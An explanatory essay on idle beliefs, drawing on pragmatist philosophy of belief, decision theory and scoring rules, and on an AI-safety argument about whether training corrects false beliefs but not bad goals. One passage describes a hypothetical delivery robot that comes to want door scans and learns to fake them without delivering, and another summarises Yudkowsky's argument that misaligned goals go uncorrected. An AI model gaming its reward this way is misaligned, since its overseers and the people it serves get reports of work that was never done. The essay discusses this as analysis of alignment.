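# False beliefs that guide no action and so escape correction

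## What is an idle belief, and why ask whether reality corrects it?

An idle belief is one that could change without changing anything its holder does. People have many of them. Someone may believe all their life that a distant river is longer than it is and never act on the mistake. Idle beliefs matter in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because of an argument that an AI's false beliefs tend to be corrected when they conflict with the facts, while nothing comparable corrects bad goals. False idle beliefs seem to be an exception. No action can go wrong because of them, so the error may last forever.

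### A robot with three false beliefs

Take a robot that carries parcels around a city. It plans its routes from a stored map, drives them, and never talks to anyone. Most of the map is right, but three entries are wrong.

Every morning the robot passes a statue in the main square. The map dates the statue to 1880, though the sculptor finished it in 1925. No delivery turns on the age of a statue and none ever will, so this belief is *permanently idle*: idle in every choice the robot could ever face. (That depends on the job. Give the robot a voice and let a tourist ask about the statue, and the belief decides the answer.)

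The robot's map shows Mill Lane running through the district across the river to the canal, but the lane actually ends at a wall. The robot has never had a parcel for that district, so a correct map would have changed none of its routes up to today. Its false belief about the lane is *idle so far*, meaning that it has made no difference to any choice until now, though a later choice may depend on it. When the robot gets its first parcel for a canal address, it will follow Mill Lane to the wall.

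The map also marks the alley behind the market as closed. Builders closed it last spring but reopened it a month later. The alley would cut a daily run from 12 minutes to 8, but the robot believes it is shut and takes the main road. This belief determines the route every morning, so it is not idle. It is an *off-path belief*, a belief about what would follow from options the agent never takes. The mistake adds about 24 hours of driving a year, but the robot never discovers it, because the main road takes 12 minutes, as the map predicts, and the belief keeps the robot from trying the alley.

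### Beliefs, world models and policies

In this sense, the robot believes that the alley is closed if its internal picture of the city shows the alley as closed, whether or not the robot has an inner life. Beliefs also come in degrees, called *credences*, which range from 0 to 1. The robot might have a credence of 0.95 that the alley is closed and only 0.6 that Mill Lane runs through.

The robot's whole internal picture is its *world model*, which is whatever in an agent represents how its surroundings are and how they respond to actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the term about as broadly, as a learned representation of aspects of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. Zhu stresses that such a model need only capture what is useful for prediction and decisions. An idle belief, by contrast, is something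 in the model that the agent's decisions do not need.

A *policy* is a rule for how an agent acts in each situation. In the usual notation, which Zhu follows, π(a | h, g) is the probability that the agent takes action a, given its current task g and its history h of observations and actions. For the delivery robot, g might be "take this parcel to 14 Canal Street".

This makes it possible to say exactly what it means for a belief to change no choice. Let π be the robot's present policy. Let π* be the policy it would have if someone corrected one false belief and left the rest of the world model alone. The belief is idle over a set of situations if π(a | h, g) = π*(a | h, g) for every action a and every pair of history and task in the set. The statue belief passes this test on all the pairs the robot could ever meet. The Mill Lane belief passes on all the pairs it has met until now and fails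 on the first canal address. The alley belief fails on the first morning. (Leaving the rest of the model alone is harder than it sounds, because beliefs hang together. A robot that learns the date of the statue may have to revise the date of the square.)

*Feedback* is anything that reaches an agent from outside and can change its beliefs or policy. Examples include a wall at the end of a lane, a low score from a trainer, or a camera image that differs from the forecast.

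Two mathematical results give some reason to think that AI systems that learn what to do by trial can have false beliefs, even if nobody builds a model of the world into them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that stays within a fixed margin of the best possible performance across a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its surroundings, and it recovers the model from what the agent does under different goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, to randomness, and to less general agents. It also restates how precise the original method is. If an agent can achieve every goal of depth n, where depth measures how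 much planning a goal takes, the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the depth halves the error.

This method cannot detect permanently idle beliefs. It infers an agent's model from the agent's choices, and two robots that disagree only about the statue make the same choices, so it would return the same model for both. The theorems therefore give good reason to think capable agents accurately model whatever their goals make them deal with, but no reason to think the rest of what they represent is accurate.

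### Yudkowsky's claim that reality "hits back"

The best-known statement of the argument about beliefs and goals is in *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list from June 2022 of 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a human's or broader, would by default kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the research institute MIRI, which also publishes the list on its website. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a mostly critical reappraisal, finds that the predictions of his critic Paul Christiano have held up better over the past four years than Yudkowsky's, but still treats the list as the most authoritative account of Yudkowsky's views.

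Item 21 starts with questions that each have something close to a single answer, such as what the environment is really like and which outputs have which effects. A simple training process that keeps adjusting a system to reduce its errors will therefore push the system towards that answer. When a belief is wrong, Yudkowsky writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions."

Training corrects a neural network by comparing its forecasts with what actually happened. The training program computes a loss, a number that grows with the error, and an algorithm called gradient descent then shifts each of the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Yudkowsky holds that this repairs faulty ways of forming beliefs as well as single false beliefs, and that the repairs fit in easily with everything else the network has learned to predict.

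He sees no such pressure on goals. A utility function, which scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them, can take endlessly many forms, and many of them are stable, meaning that an agent with that goal would keep it after thinking it over. Training checks behaviour on a limited range of cases, so it doesn't correct a goal that gives the right behaviour on those cases and the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

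Suppose two delivery robots are trained on deliveries that all end with a scan at the recipient's door. One comes to want people to have their parcels, and the other comes to want scans. They behave alike on every training run and earn the same reward. They also forecast traffic, stairs and rain equally well, so their forecasting errors will never reveal the difference. Their behavior differs only when the second robot finds a way to produce scans without delivering anything, and even then nothing it observes shows that it wants the wrong thing.

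Yudkowsky's own example is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors by a single standard, how well they passed on their genes. Their abilities eventually took people to the Moon, but people did not come to care about passing on their genes as much as possible, and they invented contraception. He concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." To generalize is to keep working in situations unlike those of training, and an AI is aligned if it has the goals its makers intended. In item 22 he gives a supporting reason. He thinks intelligence works across so many domains because it has a relatively simple core structure, which training can find and which then works nearly everywhere, and he sees no such simple core for alignment.

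In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, expects the same failure when AI systems begin to work well in domains that are far beyond their training and let them reshape the world. *Sharp left turn discourse* summarizes the optimists' reply that an AI robustly motivated to be obedient would keep that motivation in a wide variety of situations.

That dispute is about goals. Idle beliefs challenge the half of the argument about beliefs, and they do so through Yudkowsky's own description of how goals go uncorrected. Something can fit every case that training covers and still be wrong on a wider range. The Mill Lane entry is wrong beyond the routes the robot has driven, but it has done no harm on those routes and nothing there corrects it.

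A difference still appears when the robot leaves its familiar range. If it meets the wall at the end of Mill Lane, it has a reason of its own to correct its map, because it wants to deliver the parcel. The robot that wants scans and learns to fake them meets no such obstacle and, by its own standards, has nothing to correct. So the belief half of Yudkowsky's argument holds for Mill Lane only in a weaker form, in which reality will correct the belief if the robot ever relies on it. Even this weaker form does not hold for the statue.

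### Predictions or choices?

Whether the statue escapes correction depends on what does the correcting. Yudkowsky writes about predictions. The idea that idle beliefs escape correction comes instead from pragmatism, a philosophical tradition that ties belief to action. In that tradition, a belief is exposed to correction when someone makes a choice based on it.

Both ideas turn up in discussions of AI, often without being clearly distinguished. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, defends a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's, but much of its argument depends on the model using its beliefs. In its main example, a model has learned a false rule of thumb in training, that problems with logarithms almost always have answers starting with the digit 2. Later the model needs a logarithm for a real task and gets it wrong, so the code that depends on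 it fails to run or poorly simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. The model looks for the error, finds the bad logarithm and recalculates it without the rule. The essay also allows that the model might simply notice that the answer is inconsistent with other facts it has learned. But in the main version the correction depends on a task that needs logarithms, so a model that never gets such a task can keep the false rule.

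The essay calls the laws of physics and logic "an omnipresent supervisor you cannot hack or escape." This seems fair for the logarithm rule, at least in a system that does a lot of engineering. It is much less obvious for the date of a statue, because having the date wrong has no physical consequences for a parcel robot.

Now suppose that, besides planning routes, the robot constantly predicts the next image from its camera, and its makers train it on the errors. If the statue has a plaque that reads 1925, a robot that expects 1880 will get part of the image wrong each morning. Training will push it towards the right date, although no route has ever depended on that date. Without the plaque, this pressure would probably disappear, unless the date affects something else the camera can see. So if feedback works through prediction, the only beliefs that escape correction are those that make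 no difference to anything the agent observes and learns from. If feedback works only through choices, every idle belief escapes. There could be many of these, since a system trained on a large library may hold dates for thousands of statues and act on almost none of them.

Prediction does not remove the dependence on choice, however. Zhu distinguishes between models that learn regularities by passive observation and models that predict how the environment responds to actions. A route planner needs the second kind, because it has to predict what would happen if the robot turned left. But the robot's driving records cover only the turns it has made. It has never turned into the market alley, so it has no prediction error there to learn from. It might still learn about the alley by watching, if a van happened to come out as it passed.

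The first question is how large the untested part of a capable AI's world model would be, once we count everything that can test a belief. The second is whether errors in that part threaten safety or only make the AI less accurate. A permanently idle belief is the easy case, at least for the AI's own conduct, because by definition correcting it would change nothing the AI does. The false belief about Mill Lane is harder, because its first test is a real delivery and the robot learns the truth by failing. When the failure is a wall and a detour, the robot loses only a few minutes. But Yudkowsky argues in item 3 of his list that once people run sufficiently powerful systems, they can no longer learn from the worst mistakes, because nobody survives to try again. He means people's mistakes in building an AI, but the same problem arises with a false belief inside one if the first action that relies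 on it causes damage on that scale.

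## Why have philosophers tied belief to action?

The philosophers who first tied belief to action wanted to know what a belief is. Someone who believes that a footbridge is rotten and someone who merely imagines it may have the same picture in mind, so the picture cannot explain why only one of them is a believer. In *The Emotions and the Will* (1859), the Scottish philosopher and psychologist Alexander Bain held that the difference lies in what a person is ready to do, so the believer is the one who will not step on the bridge.

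### From Bain to Ramsey

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American logician who founded pragmatism, later recalled that a friend often urged on him Bain's definition of belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act". Peirce thought pragmatism was little more than a corollary of this definition. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) and *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he described a belief as a habit, a standing rule for action. Doubt is the discomfort we feel when something upsets the habit, and inquiry is the effort to get rid of that doubt. This account of correction seems to leave out any belief that no surprise can upset, because nobody starts to inquire without doubt. The parcel robot has a habit of this kind about Mill Lane, which no canal parcel has yet upset.

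The 1878 essay also contains the *pragmatic maxim*, a rule for working out what an idea means. It holds that our whole idea of a thing is our idea of its effects that could conceivably have practical bearings. By this rule, calling a diamond hard means that most other substances will not scratch it. Peirce himself raised a difficult case, a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything presses on it. In 1878 he thought that whether to call it hard was only a question of how to arrange our language. By 1905, in *Issues of Pragmaticism*, he held instead that the diamond really was hard, because it would have resisted any attempt to scratch it. A belief that never has occasion to guide action is like that diamond. On Peirce's later view it is as real a habit as any other, even though it is never tested.

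William James, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, brought the maxim to a wide public in *Pragmatism* (1907). He argued that if it makes no practical difference to anyone which of two opinions is true, they come to the same thing and "all dispute is idle". He counted even the comfort that a religious belief gives its holder as a practical difference. An idle belief need not be idle in James's sense. The robot's belief about when the sculptor finished the statue is idle only for the robot. A historian might well care about the date, and a plaque or a foundry's account book could settle it. The question therefore passes James's test, and even a strict pragmatist has no ground for calling the robot's entry meaningless.

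According to Mellor (1995), in *F. P. Ramsey*, the editor C. K. Ogden introduced Peirce's work to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who died in 1930 at 26. Ramsey took the essence of pragmatism to be that we should define the meaning of a sentence by the actions that asserting it would lead to or, more vaguely, by its possible causes and effects. Mellor illustrates this with the belief that the pub is open. Someone who has this belief and wants a drink will go to the pub and, if the belief is true, get the drink.

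In his half of the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), Ramsey gives the example of a chicken that leaves a certain sort of caterpillar alone after unpleasant experiences with it. We can say that the chicken believes such caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it doesn't eat them. Ramsey suggests that this is a belief about poison because leaving the caterpillars alone is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. The condition under which the action is useful gives the belief its content, and the belief is true if that condition holds.

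Suppose the caterpillars are harmless and something else made the chicken ill. The chicken now passes up a meal whenever it meets a caterpillar, and it won't discover its mistake because it would have to eat one to do so. Ramsey does not discuss this, but his chicken is in the same position as the robot that avoids the market alley. So a belief can guide action without being tested, even in the example that later philosophers used to explain the tie between belief and action.

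Ramsey offered this account only for beliefs like the chicken's. He was mainly interested in beliefs that people put into words. He held that the importance of these beliefs also lies in their causes and effects, especially their effects, but that such a belief "may lead to no action at all, except in particular circumstances". In his 1926 paper *Truth and Probability*, he compared a belief to a lump of arsenic, which is poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it, whether or not anyone ever does. His view therefore allows for beliefs that have not yet guided any action, but beliefs that never could are harder to fit into it. Ramsey says people should want to believe what is so because the effects are more often satisfactory, and a belief that could never affect a choice gives its holder no such reason to get it right.

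### Truth as what guarantees success

The philosopher J. T. Whyte turned the remark about the chicken into a general theory in 1990. A belief's truth condition is the state of affairs that would make it true. According to Whyte's principle, which Nanay (2012) quotes in *Success semantics*, this is whatever guarantees that when the belief combines with any desire to cause an action, the action fulfils that desire. Philosophers call this theory *success semantics* because it derives what a belief means from the conditions under which actions succeed.

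*Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) gives the example of a belief that there is water in a flask. The belief leads its holder to drink from the flask when thirsty, to pour the contents into a fern's pot to keep the fern alive, or to tip the flask over embers to put them out. These actions have different aims and results, but for all of them to succeed, there would have to be water in the flask. By Whyte's principle, this is therefore what the belief is about.

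The words "any desire" matter because acting on a false belief can still satisfy some desires. Lemonade would quench the thirst and probably put out the embers, but it would not do the fern much good. Someone who used the flask only to put out fires could believe for years that it held water when it held lemonade, and every fire would go out. An action's success supports only the part of a belief that the action depends on.

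Ramsey's principle covers full beliefs, not degrees of belief (credences). Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, point out that a person with a credence of 0.5 in rain may sensibly stay at home to avoid a wet picnic, but that a half-belief cannot guarantee the success of any action. They think that what a belief is about depends on the actions it would lead to if held fully, and that degrees come afterwards. A single action shows little about what someone believes, as Mellor explains with the example of a woman who rushes outdoors bareheaded. She may expect sunshine and want to stay dry, or expect rain and want to get wet. Ramsey showed how to measure degrees of belief separately from desires by looking at people's choices among many gambles.

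### What a failed action shows

If true beliefs guarantee success, then a failed action must rest on at least one false belief. This part of the theory appeals to anyone who hopes that reality will correct an agent's mistakes, but it is also the part critics have attacked hardest.

One problem is that actions rest on many beliefs at once. I may be right about the water and still go thirsty because I am wrong about which bag the flask is in. Simon Blackburn, whom Nanay quotes, writes that even someone who has grasped a fact correctly may have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head". The standard reply treats the problem like a set of simultaneous equations. My belief about the water combines with a belief about the bag when I drink, one about the fern when I water it, and one about the fire when I put it out. By comparing these combinations, we can work out what each belief contributes.

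The reply works for meaning, but it requires a belief to guide several actions in combination with different beliefs. Finding out which belief caused a failure requires the same. If an agent has used a belief in only one kind of action, there is too little evidence to separate its contribution from those of the other beliefs involved. If the agent has never used it, there is no such evidence. Dokic and Engel deal with unused beliefs by saying that the relevant actions are typically those to which a belief *would* lead. This explains what the belief means but doesn't supply the missing evidence about whether it is true.

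Robert Brandom raised a harder objection, that ignorance can make an action fail just as error can. Suppose I rightly believe I filled the flask, but it has a hole I don't know about. I go thirsty although none of my beliefs is false. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way, and that this "no-impediment belief" is the false one. Nanay answers with a dilemma. If a no-impediment belief is whatever we need to believe in order to act, it is too weak to guarantee success, because people often try things they think only might work. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success when added to our other beliefs, then success follows trivially from the definition.

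Dokic and Engel try to defend the principle by appealing to *implicit* beliefs, which the agent has never considered but would be justified in forming from the experience of acting. When I drink from the flask, I am in a position to know that it has no hole, even if I never think about holes. This answers a complaint they quote from John Perry, that someone reaching for a glass would otherwise need a belief about the force of gravity. González de Prado Salas objects that the reply works only when the action succeeds. If I fail to get a drink, my failure doesn't justify believing that the flask is sound, so the false belief the principle needs is missing in the problem case. The objection seems to me decisive against this version of the reply.

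Actions based on false beliefs can also succeed. González de Prado Salas imagines a traveller who wrongly thinks that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but whose watch is an hour fast. The two errors cancel, and the traveller catches the train. Dokic and Engel take a less accidental case from David Papineau, in which people can fight better because they falsely believe they will come through unhurt. Whyte's defenders reply that a false belief would make at least one of the actions it could lead to fail. That may be so, but a traveller who takes one train a week performs very few of those actions. An action's success or failure is therefore only weak evidence of whether the beliefs behind it are true.

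Nanay narrows success semantics to the simple states that directly guide bodily movement, such as those that steer a hand towards a cup, and he does not count these as beliefs. His version therefore does not cover beliefs about the date of a statue.

### The weather watchers

Some beliefs do not seem to cause any action. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined an extreme case, the weather watchers, a species that has beliefs and desires about the weather but is constitutionally incapable of acting on them. A weather watcher may expect rain by noon and hope that it holds off, but it cannot fetch an umbrella or warn a neighbour. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, reads the story mainly as an objection to the view that wanting something is being disposed to act, and thinks the objection succeeds. The story is also a problem for Bain's view of belief, since a weather watcher has beliefs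 but is not prepared to act on anything.

A defender of Bain might say that the weather watchers would act if they had limbs. Strawson replies, and Milligan (2007) agrees in *Whimsical Desires*, that the trigger for a disposition cannot include turning the thing into an agent. Salt needs water before it dissolves, but if a trigger could include any change at all, everything would have every disposition. Milligan would applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, and so would a heap of the chemicals that make up his body if someone first organised it into a person like him, but nobody thinks the heap is disposed to applaud.

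In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) keeps the idea that a belief is a set of dispositions, but he includes dispositions to have certain feelings and thoughts as well as to act. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to look there when they want one, and to say so when a guest asks. They are also disposed to feel surprise if the fridge is empty, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. A person has the belief if they fit this whole pattern well enough, and no single disposition is necessary. Some failures to act also don't count against the belief. If a man denies having beer because he doesn't want to share it, his motive excuses the denial.

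The weather watchers fit the pattern in what they feel and infer, and their inability to act excuses the rest. This seems to describe them better than Bain could. A drawback is that a system can fit only part of the pattern, and then there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether it has the belief. The parcel robot might infer the age of the square from its date for the statue, but it never mentions the date and may well feel nothing. Schwitzgebel would probably place it somewhere between believing and not believing.

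In one of his in-between cases, Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years at school, will readily agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats *anarquista* as masculine when the situation calls for it. Because the false rule doesn't guide her speech, the people she talks to have no mistake to correct, and she could keep believing it indefinitely unless someone asks her to state it.

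### Being a belief and being tested

Two claims are easy to confuse. The *definitional claim* is that a state with no bearing on action is not a belief. The *testing claim* is that nothing ever tests a belief with no bearing on action. Someone who accepts the definitional claim might think there is no need to worry about idle beliefs, since the claim implies that there aren't any.

Refusing to call the robot's entry a belief changes only what we call it. If the robot learns solely from how its deliveries go, nothing corrects its date for the statue, whether we follow Bain and deny that the entry is a belief or follow Schwitzgebel and call it something close to one. For such a robot, the testing claim holds whether or not the definitional claim does.

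The testing claim fails for some idle beliefs when an agent also learns from its predictions, as the robot with the camera does. The weather watchers are an extreme case. They make no choices that move anything, so all their beliefs are permanently idle. Even so, a watcher that expected rain by noon can see a clear sky, be surprised, and change its mind. But it may never observe anything that conflicts with its belief about a storm a thousand years ago on the far side of the planet.

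Merely possible situations matter to these two claims in different ways. If someone typed in a canal address now, the robot's planner would return a route along Mill Lane. The robot therefore already has a disposition to act, which makes the entry a belief by Ramsey's standard or that of the later Peirce. The same is true of most of the beliefs that look idle because the occasion to use them has not come up. A disposition that is never triggered can still make something a belief, but it produces no feedback.

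Ramsey's gambles also show that a belief can guide action without being tested. If someone who thinks a statue dates from 1880 is offered a bet on its date, they have to decide whether to take it, so a previously idle belief now guides a choice. But if nobody ever looks up the date, the bet can't be settled and the belief is no better tested than before.

The robot cannot bet, so its belief about the statue is harder to tie to action in this way. We could say that it would answer "1880" if it had a voice. Strawson's limit allows this, because the robot is already an agent. Milligan thinks that the limit is too weak and that we also need to rule out some changes to existing agents, but not all, since even noticing that an opera has ended changes the listener. It is not obvious how much we can alter the robot in imagination before we are describing a different robot.

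## When does a false belief change no decision?

Whatever we call the robot's entry about the statue, we can ask whether correcting it would lead to better choices. We can use decision theory to answer such questions with numbers. Suppose the nuisance of carrying an umbrella counts as a loss of 1, and getting wet counts as a loss of 10. Carrying the umbrella then means a loss of 1 in any weather, while going without it means an average loss of 10 times the chance of rain. The two losses are equal when that chance is 0.1, which is called the *decision threshold*. The best choice is to carry the umbrella if one's credence in rain is above 0.1, and to leave it at home if it is below.

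Suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 10, so it makes sense to carry one when the chance of rain is above 0.1. It rains on three in ten days like today, so the right credence is 0.3. A pessimist with a credence of 0.9 carries the umbrella, as would anyone who knew the true chance, so the mistake does no harm. An optimist with a credence of 0.05 leaves the umbrella at home and loses 3 on average (10 × 0.3), which is 2 more than the loss from carrying it. The optimist's error is smaller than the pessimist's (0.25 against 0.6), but it changes the decision because it puts the credence below the 0.1 threshold.

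### What is it worth to find out?

The *value of information* is the expected value of the best choice with the facts, minus the expected value of the best choice without them. At a credence of 0.3 in rain, the best choice without further facts is to carry the umbrella, for a loss of 1. Someone who knew in advance whether it would rain would carry it only on wet days, for an average loss of 0.3, so the information is worth 0.7.

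The same calculation gives a value of 1 − c for any credence c above the threshold and 9c for any below it. This value peaks at 0.9 when c is at the threshold and falls to zero as c approaches 0 or 1. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, credits I. J. Good with showing that free information never has negative expected value. It can easily have no value, though. A forecast that will move a credence of 0.3 to either 0.2 or 0.4 is worth nothing here, because either credence is high enough to justify taking the umbrella.

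An idle question is different from a harmless error. A question is idle if no answer to it would change the best choice, so information about it has zero value. If the umbrella cost 12 to carry, getting wet would be better, and whether it will rain would be an idle question when deciding whether to carry it. The date of the statue is an idle question for the parcel robot. A harmless error is a wrong credence on the right side of the threshold. The pessimist's error is harmless, but the question is not idle, because a reliable answer is worth 0.7.

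The pessimist, however, values the answer at only 0.1, and this underestimate can do damage. Suppose a perfect forecast goes on sale for 0.4. Someone with the right credence buys it, because 0.4 for the forecast plus an average of 0.3 for carrying the umbrella on wet days is 0.7, less than the 1 for carrying it every day. The pessimist expects to need the umbrella on nine days in ten, puts the total at 1.3, and declines. The error was harmless before the forecast was available, but it now loses the pessimist 0.3 a day and prevents the purchase that would correct it. Whether an error is harmless therefore depends on the available options, including the option of looking something up.

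An agent with a credence of 1 in something false sees no value in checking it, however much depends on the answer. So when an agent sees no value in checking a belief, it can't conclude that the answer is irrelevant to its decisions.

### One credence, many decisions

A credence in rain also bears on whether to walk or drive and whether to call off a picnic, and each choice has its own threshold. Levinstein adds up the losses a credence leads to across all these choices, using a theorem that the statistician Mark Schervish published in 1989.

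To put every yes-or-no decision into the same form, we first subtract any loss that no belief could have avoided. Here we subtract 1 on a wet day, because even the best choice loses that much. The remaining losses come from mistakes, and they are 1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 9 for going without one on a wet day. They add up to 10, which Levinstein calls the stakes, so the two mistakes make up 0.1 and 0.9 of the stakes. In general, in a decision with threshold t, acting on a claim that turns out false loses t times the stakes, and failing to act on a claim that turns out true loses (1 − t) times the stakes. If the right credence is p, a credence on the wrong side of t loses the distance between p and t, times the stakes. For the optimist, this gives 0.2 × 10 = 2, as before.

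An agent usually doesn't know which decisions are coming. Levinstein therefore gives each threshold a weight w(t), which is how likely the agent thinks it is to face a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the stakes it expects there. If the claim is true, an agent with credence c goes wrong in every decision with a threshold above c, because it fails to act. If the claim is false, it goes wrong in every decision with a threshold below c. Adding up these mistakes gives its expected loss:

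if the claim is true, ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, for t from c to 1

if the claim is false, ∫ t w(t) dt, for t from 0 to c

By Schervish's theorem, these two formulas always make up a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty for credences that is lowest on average when an agent reports its true credence. With some generalization, and apart from a few degenerate cases, every proper scoring rule arises in this way from some set of weights. The mixture is proper because an agent expects to do at least as well in any single decision by following its own credence as by following any other, so it expects the same of the weighted total.

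Some natural penalties fail this test. Suppose we penalize a credence by its plain distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Someone with a credence of 0.7 then expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.3 for reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. In Levinstein's example, someone draws a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Under the distance rule, a credence of 0 in each colour gets a lower total penalty than a credence of 1/3 in each, whichever ball comes out.

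The two best-known proper rules come from simple weights. If every threshold has a weight of 2, the loss is 2∫(1 − t) dt from c to 1, or (1 − c)², when the claim is true, and 2∫t dt from 0 to c, or c², when it is false. This loss is the *Brier score*, the squared distance between a credence and the truth. It suits an agent who is equally likely to face any threshold. In Levinstein's illustration, someone will offer you a bet that pays $2 if the claim is true, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2.

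If the weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), 1 − t cancels in the first integral and leaves ∫(1/t) dt from c to 1, which is −ln c. In the second integral, t cancels and leaves −ln(1 − c). These two results make up *log loss*, which developers also use to train language models. Its weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, so it suits an agent that expects its most important decisions to depend on near-certainties.

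The extra losses of the pessimist and the optimist, compared with someone who has the right credence of 0.3, show how much the mix of decisions matters:

| Credence in rain | Umbrella decision | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

The columns use different units, so numbers can only be compared within a column. The pessimist does worse on both scores because they include many decisions with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, which someone who only decides about umbrellas never faces.

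### Which errors stay idle?

If an agent has credence c when the right credence is p, the extra loss depends only on the thresholds between c and p. An error is therefore idle when the agent will face no threshold between them. This covers both harmless errors and idle questions, which have no thresholds.

Levinstein points out that whether he puts the chance of his house burning down next year at 0.01 or 0.0001 makes a large difference to what he should pay for insurance, but whether he puts it at one in a million or one in ten million makes almost no difference. This depends on how much he can lose. A precaution that costs 1 and fully prevents a loss of L is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 1/L. For a loss of 5 million, that threshold is one in five million, which lies between his two smaller estimates. If the true chance is one in a million, an agent that believes it is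 one in ten million skips the precaution and does worse by 4 on average. So a difference between tiny probabilities that doesn't affect a householder's decisions can affect those of an agent that deals with very large losses.

The more varied the decisions an agent bases on a belief, the more likely an error in it is to change at least one of them. As a rough model, suppose the agent acts when its probability for some event is above a threshold, and that each decision's threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. If the probability is off by d, the chance that the error changes none of n decisions is (1 − d)ⁿ. For an error of 0.1, that chance is 90 per cent for one decision, 35 per cent for ten and about half of one per cent for fifty. For an error of 0.01, it is still 61 per cent for fifty. Choosing whether to carry an umbrella on a thousand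 mornings counts as only one decision in this model if the inconvenience of carrying it and of getting wet stays the same, because the threshold is the same each time.

Variety helps only with claims that some decision depends on. Levinstein expects a person's credence in rain to matter far more than their credence that the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. The parcel robot could drive every street in the city and still never face a decision that depends on the statue's date. Even an error that changes a choice may go unnoticed, as with the robot's mistake about the market alley.

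Levinstein's weights describe the decisions an agent expects to face, and the agent may be wrong about those as well. A robot that was sure it would never deliver across the river would put no weight on whether Mill Lane reaches the canal. It would judge a false entry about that street harmless until it had to deliver a parcel to the canal. To tell whether an error really changes no decision, we need to know which decisions the agent will actually face.

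The decisions an agent expects to face also affect what it tries to find out. Levinstein imagines a sports fan with a credence of 0.5 that her team will win tonight. She can either look up who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or take a 20 per cent chance of learning the result and otherwise learn nothing. If the Brier score reflects the decisions she expects, she should look up the pitcher (an expected loss of 0.1875 against 0.2). If log loss does, she should take the chance of learning the result (0.55 against 0.56). By the same logic, an agent that chooses what to investigate based on the decisions it expects will not investigate claims it expects never to use. Any mistakes it already has about those claims will stay unless something corrects them by accident.

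Levinstein's method is harder to apply to a whole world model than to rain. It treats each decision as a bet on a single claim, but many decisions depend on several. Someone who takes an umbrella in rain or snow is betting on "rain or snow". Suppose the right credences are 0.25 for rain and 0.05 for snow, and that it won't do both. A person who swaps them still gets the right total of 0.3 and makes the right choice. The two errors have no effect until a decision depends on snow alone, such as whether to fit winter tyres. The method also leaves out beliefs about what one's own actions would bring about. In Levinstein's example, it scores your credence that you will be promoted, but not your credence that you will be promoted if you bribe your boss. A robot that plans routes has many beliefs about what its actions would bring about.

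### Is an idle error a defect?

If accuracy matters only because it leads to better choices, an error that never affects a choice is not a defect. Many philosophers think accuracy also matters for its own sake. The strictest version of this view, which Alvin Goldman named *veritism*, holds that in thinking, only true belief has basic value and only false belief has basic disvalue. On this view, the wrong date of 1880 for the statue makes the robot's map worse, even if nobody ever uses the map again.

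The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* gives a good reason to find veritism attractive. We think people ought to respect their evidence, and veritism can explain why, because doing so tends to make beliefs accurate. Without an explanation, the duty to respect evidence looks like a brute fact. The practical explanation, that accurate beliefs help us act well, works for beliefs about rain but poorly for idle questions. Someone who reads "1925" on a plaque and still believes, for no reason, that the date is 1880 seems to be making a mistake, even if nothing they do will ever depend on the date.

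In 1998 James Joyce tried to show how much follows from accuracy alone, without appealing to bets or other decisions. He proved that if someone's credences break the laws of probability, another set of credences obeys them and is more accurate however the facts turn out. But the proof works only if we measure inaccuracy with a strictly proper rule, under which a person expects any credence other than their own to receive a higher penalty. Levinstein objects that reflection on accuracy alone gives us little reason to require such a rule, since plain distance from the truth seems at least as natural a measure. Thinking about decisions does give us a reason to require one. This seems to me a real difficulty for those who want to rely on accuracy alone, though Levinstein allows that they may yet find an explanation of their own.

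Most people who value accuracy don't think all truths matter equally. *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) gives an example in which a true belief about the correct fundamental theory of physics has a value of 10 and a false one −20, while a true belief about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park has a value of 1 and a false one −2. On these values, a mistake about the grass is still a defect, but a small one. A purist, who values accuracy for its own sake, has to explain where the weights come from. If physics counts for more because it is more useful, the purist is relying on the practical account.

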